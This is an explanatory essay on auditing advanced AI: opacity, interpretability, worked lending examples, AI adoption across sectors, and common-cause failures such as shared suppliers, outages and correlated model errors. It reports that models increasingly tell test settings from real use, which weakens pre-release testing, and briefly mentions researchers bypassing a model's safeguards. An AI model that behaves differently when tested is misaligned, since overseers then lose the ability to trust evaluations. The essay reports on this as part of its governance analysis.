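# Simultaneous deployment of advanced AI across sectors and the limits of human auditability

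## What does it mean to audit an AI system, and to understand one?

An audit is a structured check, by someone independent of the work, of whether a system or organisation meets a stated standard. Accountants audit company books, and inspectors audit factories and hospitals. Over roughly the last decade, regulators, researchers and companies have begun to audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI system may work well even though nobody, including its makers, can explain how it reaches its results, a difficulty that seldom arises when auditing company books.

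The difficulty is more pressing because AI is used so widely. Cars and aircraft each entered one domain, which developed its own inspectors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the most capable AI systems are instead entering many critical sectors at once, often with less independent scrutiny than cars or food supplies receive.

### Programs that nobody wrote

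Most software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. A bank's lending program might contain a line that refuses anyone with three missed payments in a year, and an auditor could find that line and ask who put it there. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers, with no line that states such a rule. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a "weight", adds up the products and passes on a result. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where b is another adjustable number and f is a fixed, simple function.

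The weights come from training. Developers start with arbitrary values, feed in an example and compare the network's output with the output they wanted. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. People choose the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but not the individual weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose early layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces or objects. Those features happen to be easy to name, but training does not require a network to build its features from concepts that people have words for.

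A foundation model is a large general-purpose network that underlies many different products and services. The name comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which treats adaptability to many tasks as the defining feature. Developers also have a financial reason to reuse one model widely. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, and according to *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), developers can recover such costs only through repeated use.

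Customers rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as running code or placing orders. Developers build one by adding software that gives a model memory and tools. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

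### Checking and explaining

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, explainability and auditability, which people often confuse. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability is whether humans can understand the system's decisions. Auditability is the degree to which a system's design, records and access arrangements make an independent check possible, and it depends on things such as documentation, logs and a traceable path from data to decision.

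On this account, a system can be auditable without being explainable. Yet Verma and colleagues also count the opacity of complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing. The two claims are compatible because opacity is a barrier for some audit standards and not others. An auditor can check that no more than 2% of approved borrowers default by counting defaults, but checking that every refused applicant receives the true reason requires explaining the system's decisions, which is harder when the model is opaque.

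An audit produces assurance, or justified confidence, which comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from a few weeks of testing to continuous inspection designed to catch deliberate deception. They distinguish verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. An audit may include both. It also matters who conducts the audit. A company's own audit team can find faults early, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders give internal audits less credence, partly because companies seldom publish the results.

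Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanistic branch of the field as an attempt to uncover the mechanisms by which trained networks work. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to concern the model itself, refer to things really present in it, trace the causal process from end to end, and be falsifiable. A fluent account of why an application was refused may satisfy the applicant and still meet none of these conditions.

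### What an auditor can examine

The most ordinary evidence for an audit is a record of the decision, showing the input, the version of the system that ran, the output, and who approved it. According to Verma and colleagues, developers in a fast-moving industry tend to regard such documentation as optional and time-consuming. If nobody kept a log, the auditor may be unable to reconstruct the decision.

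Testing a system's behaviour takes far less cooperation. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs, without seeing its internal workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. Later evidence undermines the paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and pre-release test scores did not reliably predict later performance.

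Auditors can also study a system's past outputs. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labeled high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The maker, Northpointe, disputed the charge of bias and kept the formula secret. According to Verma and colleagues, the journalists could document the disparity without the formula, but neither defendants nor independent experts could fully examine how any one score was calculated.

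White-box access lets an auditor see a model's weights and the intermediate values it computes for a given input. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), this allows auditors to run stronger attacks on the system, interpret it more closely, and train it further to observe the result. The paper also argues for access "outside the box", to code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test findings.

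Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess a developer's security, governance and safety decisions as a whole, because even a model that the developer never releases can cause harm. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors draw conclusions about the whole after examining only a part. An auditor could make this mistake by testing a bank's lending model but not the software that feeds it applicants' documents.

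### Sources of opacity

A system is opaque when its users or overseers cannot follow its workings. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale and complexity of the systems. COMPAS was opaque because of secrecy, which a court order or a confidentiality agreement could have lifted. A judge who cannot read a statistical model can hire an expert. But a network with billions of weights is hard to follow even for a statistician with full access. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, links this kind of opacity to earlier work by the philosopher Paul Humphreys.

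In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so the same program can be opaque to a borrower but clear to its engineer, who may have needed a month's study to understand it. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which do too many calculations, too quickly, for any person or group to follow in practice.

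The weak point in this definition is the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues this with a dilemma that also applies to neural networks. If the relevant elements are single multiplications, no auditor can know them all, but it is unclear why anyone would need to. If they are whole layers, an auditor can easily list them and know the output of each without understanding the network any better. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, had tried to fix the definition by calling a process opaque to someone who cannot survey every step of its justification. Beisbart finds this too narrow as well, because a person might check that every step is correct and still not understand the outcome. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is the most useful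 for auditing because it allows one lending system to be more opaque than another.

In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects to the common habit of attributing opacity to the observer's limits, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has a different source. If this is right, training better auditors will not remove that opacity.

### One refused loan, decided in three ways

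Take an applicant whom a bank has turned down, and suppose first that the bank used a scorecard with a pass mark of 205 points. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Income | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Existing debt | 45 | 40 | −5 |
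| Total | 155 | 210 | 55 |

A clerk could repeat this sum by hand, and the reasons for the refusal are almost as easy to find. In the United States, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives for a refusal to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The comparison in the table is one acceptable method, and it identifies payment history and length of residence. The auditor can also compute what would have changed the result. Average points for payment history alone would have brought the total to 190, still a refusal, while average points on both factors would have brought it to 210.

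Even the table does not show why a long residence should go with prompt repayment. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. To check whether the points are sound, an auditor needs the repayment histories of many borrowers.

Suppose instead that a neural network uses the same facts and several hundred more to estimate a 12% chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 8%. If the bank has kept the inputs, the weights and the surrounding software, the auditor can run the calculation again and inspect every multiplication in it, but there is no longer a column of points to read. The auditor can still change the inputs and watch the output. A clean payment history might lower the estimate to 7%, a longer residence might also lower it to 7%, and both together might lower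 it to 6%. Each change alone takes off five percentage points, but the two together take off only six. How much of the refusal was due to payment history then depends on the rule the auditor uses to divide six points between two factors, and defensible rules can disagree. The auditor therefore has to choose a method for inferring the principal reason. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders using AI that they could not fall back on the bureau's standard checklist of reasons where those reasons did not fit the case.

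Finally, suppose an AI agent handles the application. The bank has built it on another company's foundation model. The agent reads the applicant's bank statements and a letter from an employer, requests a credit report, asks an outside service for a fraud score, writes out a chain of thought and recommends refusal. With a complete log, the auditor can reconstruct which documents the agent opened, what each service returned and what text the model produced, all in order. Rerunning the decision is harder, because the credit report may have changed since and the model's supplier may have replaced the version the bank was using. Even with the same inputs and the same model version, such systems can give different outputs. If the auditor replays the saved file 100 times and the agent refuses 70 times, chance is part of the explanation for the original refusal.

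The auditor needs further evidence that the agent's written reasoning describes what produced the decision. The fraud score might also have been the decisive item, and its formula belongs to a third company. Under the CFPB's commentary, when a decision combines a scoring stage with a human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both if a borderline score led to the human review. An agent that weighs a score, a letter and a bank statement in one stretch of text has no such separate stages. Adding a human in the loop, a person who must approve the refusal before it takes effect, does not create them. That person's reasons can be recorded, but they may have little to do with the agent's.

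### Knowing that, knowing why, knowing when

Suppose the bank using the neural network expected 400 defaults among 10,000 loans and saw 410. The bank knows *that* the system works for those borrowers in that economy, but not *why*. The network may have learned to detect signs of a borrower's ability to repay, or it may be relying on postcodes that happened to correlate with repayment during the years covered by its training data. The bank also does not know *when* the system will stop working, as it might after a large local employer closes.

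Knowing why a model works would help predict when it will fail, but doesn't guarantee it. A bank that found its lending model relied on postcode could watch for changes in the neighbourhood. Yet lenders know how every point on a scorecard is assigned, and a recession can still surprise them. Some protection is also possible without an explanation. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse once an assumption fails. A bank could already do this for its lending model, but only for the assumptions that someone thought to write down.

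## Is AI spreading through finance, law, software and physical operations at the same time?

A bank can write down its assumptions about its borrowers and check them every month. If it builds its loan agent on another company's foundation model, the bank also depends on a supplier that may be serving insurers, law firms and software companies at the same time. How much this matters depends on whether those sectors are adopting AI together and how much they let it do.

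### What would count as "the same time"?

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a plateau. Two sectors adopt a technology simultaneously if their steep periods overlap. One could define the steep period as the years in which the share of a sector's organisations using the technology rises from 10% to 90%. If banks passed through it from 2024 to 2034 and law firms from 2027 to 2040 (invented dates), they would overlap for seven years.

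Adopting AI at the same time does not connect a bank to a law firm if the two use different systems. The connection can be measured as the probability that a randomly chosen bank and a randomly chosen law firm use the same model. If each organisation uses a single model, this probability is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, where p₁ is the share of banks using model 1 and q₁ is the share of law firms using it. For example, if half the banks use model 1 and 30% use model 2, while 40% of law firms use each, the probability that the pair shares one of these two models is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 32%.

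Most customers of a leading AI company send requests over the internet to a model that the company runs, so one update by the company can change how a bank's agent and a law firm's research tool behave on the same afternoon. Customers can often delay the change by requesting a fixed version, but only until the company retires that version. The share of customers running a new version one day after its release would be a useful measure of how quickly updates spread.

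Most published figures count organisations that "use" AI, a word that covers at least three stages. A law firm has access if it has bought licences for its lawyers, even if few of them ever log in. Use is routine if the lawyers draft with the tool every day while a partner still signs each document. The tool has authority to act if it can file the document without anyone's approval. A large share of organisations can therefore have access to AI even if almost none have given it authority to act.

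### Finance

The best recent account of AI adoption in finance is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It finds that adoption appears to have accelerated since 2024, though unevenly, with internationally active banks, large trading firms and asset managers, and payment companies relatively advanced. Banks are quickly building AI into fraud detection, document handling and internal controls. They are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions, partly because they worry about explaining those decisions. The report's overview gives no percentages, so it can't be used to plot adoption over time.

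The board's case studies, which do not name the institutions, give a better idea of what the systems do.

| Institution | What the AI does | Reported result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large international bank | Proposes rules for detecting fraud | Contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by over 20% | Fraud analysts approve every new rule |
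| Large international insurer | Drafts preliminary assessments of clients | Cut turnaround from between one and three days to about 45 seconds | Underwriters review the drafts |
| Medium-sized regional bank | Extracts financial data and drafts credit proposals for small businesses | Cut preliminary drafting from over a day to 15 minutes, with over 80% accuracy in extracting data | Credit approvers |
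| Global bank | Gathers research and drafts proposals for corporate clients | Cut preparation time by about half | Relationship managers |

The fraud system is an AI agent that runs continuously. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from transactions, card payments and its apps. The agent looks for new patterns in such data, judges how serious they are and writes rules to catch them. The bank's engineers built it in three months. The fall in losses was measured by comparing the first half of the 2026 financial year with the same period in 2025, with no similar bank as a control, so other measures may have contributed.

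The insurer's underwriters receive about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary assessments, which salespeople use to decide which insurers to approach. Underwriters used to write each assessment from a salesperson's email, but now the system reads the email and drafts the assessment. The insurer reviewed its manual work worldwide and says it eliminated about 400,000 instances of manual processing in 2025.

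In every row of the table, the AI is in routine use and a person keeps the authority to act. One reason may be the error rate, which could be nearly one item in five based on the regional bank's accuracy figure. A system with that error rate can still save an approver hours, but few banks would let it lend money unsupervised.

Trading algorithms have placed orders without human approval for decades, but they follow narrower rules or statistical models. The Financial Stability Board finds little evidence that anyone uses generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for fully autonomous trading. Firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare order instructions.

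Much of the AI in finance is also unlike the AI that law firms and software companies are buying. One regional bank's machine-learning models identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers ran into trouble. Models like these, which a bank may train itself to predict a single thing, count toward "AI adoption in finance" but don't make a bank and a law firm more likely to share a flaw.

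### Software

Adoption has gone furthest in software, especially at the companies that make AI tools. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic put its figure above 80% in May 2026. Its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The increase in useful work may be smaller, since AI may write longer programs than people would. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's view that code by its model Claude was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the time it reported in 2026.

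A scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Anthropic has applied to its own research and development, is a better guide to how work is divided. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026 and was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Leading means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the results. The 26% therefore reflects very deep routine use in which humans still approve the results, at least formally.

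It is less certain how much human approval remains in practice. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, published a ladder of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third step, heading for the fourth. On the third step, automatic reviews do much of the checking and people intervene only for exceptions. On the fourth, Claude itself starts most of the agents. If a person looks only at exceptions, the agent in effect has authority to act on everything else. Bodkin and colleagues add that the definition of "leads" does not require the supervising person to understand the work.

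OpenAI describes a similar division of labor. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. Results vary widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports from OpenAI's November figures that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

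All these figures come from companies that sell the tools. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked one of them in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing staff and studying about 11 weeks of internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) summarises METR's findings. Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR believed that AI's own help was much of the reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

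Outside the laboratories, more than 90% of organisations surveyed for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* used AI to help with coding, and 86% deployed agents on production code, the code that a working service runs on. Only 42% trusted agents to lead development work with human oversight. The survey does not measure how much of each organisation's code the agents write, but public code gives a partial indication. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code makes 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Other agents add to that share, and private code may differ, but 4.5% is far below the 80% that Anthropic reports for its own code. The gap may be closing, since Anthropic finds that the share of GitHub projects where coding agents are used has more than doubled since late 2025.

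Software is more important than its place as one sector among four suggests, because every large organisation writes or buys programs. The insurer in the table above also generated six million lines of code with an AI tool in 2025, and about 80% of its developers had adopted the tool. A bank that does not use generative AI in its lending decisions may still make those decisions with software that a general-purpose model helped to write. Such software is probably the main way the same few models are entering several sectors at the same time.

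### Law and physical operations

Law is the weakest part of the case for simultaneous adoption. The review journal Jotwell uses law firms to distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often confuse. Creating a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Jotwell describes an argument that diffusion is still a distant goal for generative AI in general.

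That judgement is not a count of law firms or courts, and other evidence has the same limitation. Fabricated case citations in court filings show that some lawyers use AI carelessly, but not how many use it. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that 49% of jobs can use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. Anthropic derived those figures by having Claude analyse conversation transcripts. They cover the whole economy and measure what AI can help with. Law firms have probably entered the rapid phase of AI adoption, because legal work is largely reading and writing, but confirming this would require a dated survey that separates licences from daily use.

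In physical operations, AI has been tested on programming robots. Anthropic asked teams of its employees, some with Claude's help and some without, to program a robot dog to find and fetch a beach ball. It later ran three trials in which a version of Claude attempted most of the programming alone. Tests like these show what a model can do with a robot, but they don't measure how many factories have bought one. Even a good test result may fall short of what a factory needs. If a packing robot handled 95% of parts correctly, a line with 1,000 parts a day would still need someone to fix 50 of them.

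Driverless taxis have authority to act but limited access, the reverse of the pattern in banks. They already carry paying passengers, and nobody approves each turn before the car makes it, but access is limited because a company has to build the cars and a city has to license them. An insurer, by contrast, can give a drafting tool to every underwriter in a week and never let it issue a policy. A ranking of the two industries by "AI adoption" would therefore depend on whether it counted access or authority to act.

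### Why one model can reach many sectors, and what slows it

Before foundation models, a company that wanted AI for contracts had to collect contracts, label them and train a model that would be useless for insurance claims. A general-purpose model can do a passable job of both from written instructions. The developer pays for training once, then pays only for the computing power each customer's requests use. An improvement to the model can also improve the contract tool and the claims tool at the same time. The Financial Stability Board lists foundation models and cloud computing among the things that have lowered barriers to adoption.

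Competition creates demand for AI. A broker who waits three days for one insurer's quote may go to another that answers in a minute. In fraud prevention, the pressure comes from criminals as well as rivals. The board points out that an institution without AI may be less able to control fraud losses, and describes a digital bank that had to strengthen its facial recognition against images criminals had made with AI.

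Liability slows deployment. A lawyer who files a false citation answers to the court even if AI wrote it, so the lawyer has a reason to check the draft. Regulation has a similar effect on lenders that must give applicants accurate reasons for their decisions. Integration with existing systems also takes time. The fraud agent took only three months to build, but the bank already had a cloud data platform and core systems that could supply data in real time. A bank whose records sit in several old databases would have to fix those first. Robots need all of this plus hardware, which costs more to reproduce than software.

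These obstacles make it harder for an organisation to let an AI system act, but do little to stop it from buying access. Finance, law and software could therefore all get wide access to AI within a few years of one another, but differ by decades in when they let it act.

### How fast will it spread?

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their central prediction that transformative economic and social effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)".

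*AI as Normal Technology* argues that invention, product development, early adoption and adaptation each run at their own pace. Narayanan illustrates this with programming in slides for a talk on the essay. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adoption is individuals building simple apps with it. Adaptation would be a world of extremely personalised software, in which people have changed their habits and businesses have reorganised around the tool. A laboratory can speed up invention by buying more computers, but that does not make a hospital reorganise its wards any sooner.

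The two have since refined their position. Narayanan (July 2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to make the trials faster.

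They contrast this with "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies. A serious argument for this view is that if AI speeds up AI research, capabilities may improve so fast that systems can do the integration work, design the trials and build the robots. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that recursive self-improvement, the exception Narayanan allowed for, "is starting to happen across the industry".

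The disagreement is partly about which kinds of task are speeding up. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR's doubling does not contradict this finding, because it concerns well-specified tasks. But the boundary between the two kinds of task keeps shifting, and OpenAI's "intern" now handles some well-defined tasks that used to take a skilled researcher several days.

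Software is the strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will take decades to spread. AI writes three quarters of the new code at three of the leading AI companies, and it has changed how they work within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that programming is unusual. A programmer can run the code at once to see whether it works, no regulator licenses each change, and the companies with the highest figures make the tools themselves. None of this is true of mortgages or lawsuits. Even so, their thesis would be easier to test if they put dates on the stages, because otherwise almost any rapid uptake can count as "early adoption".

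The evidence from finance supports them, at least on how much authority AI has to act. Large banks have had access to capable models for several years, but in the board's case studies people still approve the fraud rules and review the underwriting drafts. Use is also less evenly spread than one would expect of a general-purpose technology. In November 2025, according to Anthropic, ten tasks made up 24% of use on its Claude.ai service and 32% of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to its models, both up from the previous report. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) calls AI "still a rounding error" in everyday life.

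Routine use of AI is rising in software and finance at the same time. The same is likely but unproven in law, and physical operations are probably behind. Broad authority to act is still rare in all four, apart from special-purpose systems such as trading algorithms and driverless taxis, and perhaps parts of the AI laboratories. This does not settle how fast the rest will follow, but sectors can adopt AI at the same time even if adoption is slow. For example, if each sector takes 20 years to adopt AI and law starts five years after software, the two will overlap for 15 years, whereas if each takes three years, software will finish before law begins.

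## Why would separate organisations fail at the same moment?

Separate organisations can fail at the same moment because they share a component, supplier, input or flaw. This is called a common-cause failure, and it can stop a bank and a law firm on the same morning even if they have never dealt with each other. In a cascade, by contrast, one system's failure disrupts the next.

Organisations that share a supplier can all fail at once, even if each fails no more often than it would alone. Suppose each of 100 banks is out of action one day in 100 (invented figures). If their failures are independent, about one bank is down on a typical day, and its customers can use another. If all 100 depend on a single supplier that fails one day in 100, they all work on 99 days and all stop on the other. Each bank works 99% of the time in both cases, so an auditor who examines one bank's record cannot tell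 which case applies.

### A shared supplier

The best-known recent example involved no AI. The security company CrowdStrike sells software that runs deep inside its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new threats. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update containing a faulty file (Channel File 291, according to TechInformed), which crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But many of them ran essential services. The business school IMD cites flight-tracking data showing that nearly 4,000 flights were delayed or cancelled in the United States alone. A month later, *Who's liable for tech glitches that upend a company's operations?* (Kell, 2024) reported that many people were asking who should pay when a vendor's mistake stops a business.

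Some organisations fared better because they differed from others. TechInformed notes that companies with a mixture of Windows, Linux and Mac computers suffered less. Fortune (2024) reported that the cloud company Akamai felt no direct impact because its IT department had to approve vendors' updates before anyone downloaded them. However, a company that tests a security update for a week is exposed for that week to the attacks the update would have stopped.

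In June 2026 customers lost two AI models at once, although neither had broken down. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered on 12 June that no foreign national could use either model. The order included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

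Customers who bought the model through another company lost access too. Amazon's cloud service revoked access for all users in all regions, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant. Two firms that had chosen different cloud companies would still have lost the model on the same evening.

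Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Customers who had tested their software against the June version therefore had reason to test it again.

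There is little public information about how the withdrawal affected customers' work. Anthropic and GitHub both apologised for the disruption without describing it. Twimbit, an advisory firm, judged that the immediate damage was limited because Fable 5 was three days old and most business teams had not yet built anything serious on it. This is an opinion rather than a count, but it is plausible, especially since older Claude models remained available. The episode shows that a model can disappear worldwide within hours, but it gives little idea of the damage if thousands of businesses had relied on that model for a year.

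Such a loss can be minor when a substitute is readily available. On 16 July, a fault at a model provider caused errors for Copilot users who had chosen Fable 5. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4% over four and a half hours, with a peak of about 31%. Users could avoid the errors by selecting another model.

Substitutes are less useful if they fail together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which Walker called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about 34 minutes, while Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue. It also reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to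 its "impacted compute partners". Nobody has confirmed a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or the three services shared a dependency that outsiders could not see.

Coincidence is hard to rule out because its likelihood depends heavily on how often each service fails. If each has trouble for one hour in 100, independently of the others, all three will overlap for one hour in a million, or about one hour every 114 years. If each has trouble for three hours in 100, they will overlap for about one hour every four years. Customers are often no better informed than outsiders. According to Rallies, which summarises an IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives, 91% lacked enough visibility into the dependencies among their AI vendors, models and infrastructure, and 71% of organisations found it difficult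 to switch their main AI vendor.

### A shared way of reasoning

Organisations with separate suppliers can still make the same mistake if their models have learned to reason alike. A bank might use ten models to value a property and take the average, hoping that one model's overestimate will cancel another's underestimate. How well this works depends on the correlation between the models' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

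Suppose there are N models, each with an average error of zero and the same variance, σ², which measures how widely its errors spread. Every pair has correlation ρ, so the covariance of each pair is ρσ². The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances plus all the covariances, counting each pair in both orders. There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. Averaging divides the sum by N, which divides its variance by N²:

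Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the bank adds models. The second, ρσ², does not contain N. It is the risk floor, the part of the group's combined error that remains however many models the bank adds.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimates this floor at 0.010 for AI models making trading decisions, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. This implies a ρ of about 0.48. With that value, the formula gives these results:

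| Number of models | Variance of the average at this correlation | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 5 | 0.0122 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Ten of these models have about five times the variance of ten independent ones, and 100 of them do no better than about two independent models. Ross and colleagues checked the formula against their data only for groups of two to eight, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

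The researchers gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and worked out how strongly it usually responded to the price gap. They then calculated the remainder, which is the difference between the model's average answer in a scenario and its usual response to that price gap. If a model usually buys 20 shares when the price is $20 too low but buys 26 in one scenario, the remainder is six shares. For each of the 21 pairs of models, the researchers calculated how closely the remainders moved together.

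Ross and colleagues found that the correlation was higher among more capable models, whether they measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning or with a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. Having the same provider did not significantly predict the correlation. They conclude that buying from more companies does not address its main source.

This conclusion is too strong for the data. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and one unusual model could skew the whole result. Ordinary significance tests assume independence and would overstate the certainty. The test of shared providers is weaker still. The paper lists capability scores for eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven models came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, and a real effect could easily go unnoticed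 in so few.

The remainders are also not necessarily errors. If analysts are optimistic and two models both buy a little more than usual, their remainders will be correlated even if buying more was sensible, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can be well reasoned. The figure of 0.48 therefore measures how much the models deviate in the same direction, and only some of those shared deviations are mistakes.

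Better evidence on mistakes comes from Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing among the three wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models that shared an architecture or provider made more similar errors, contrary to what Ross and colleagues found for providers. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different providers and architectures. Buying from several companies therefore probably helps, but less than one would hope. The same limit applies to using one company's model to audit another's.

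In a monoculture, many organisations rely on the same or very similar models. The resulting correlated errors can be harmful even if no single decision is disastrous. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each of them alone.

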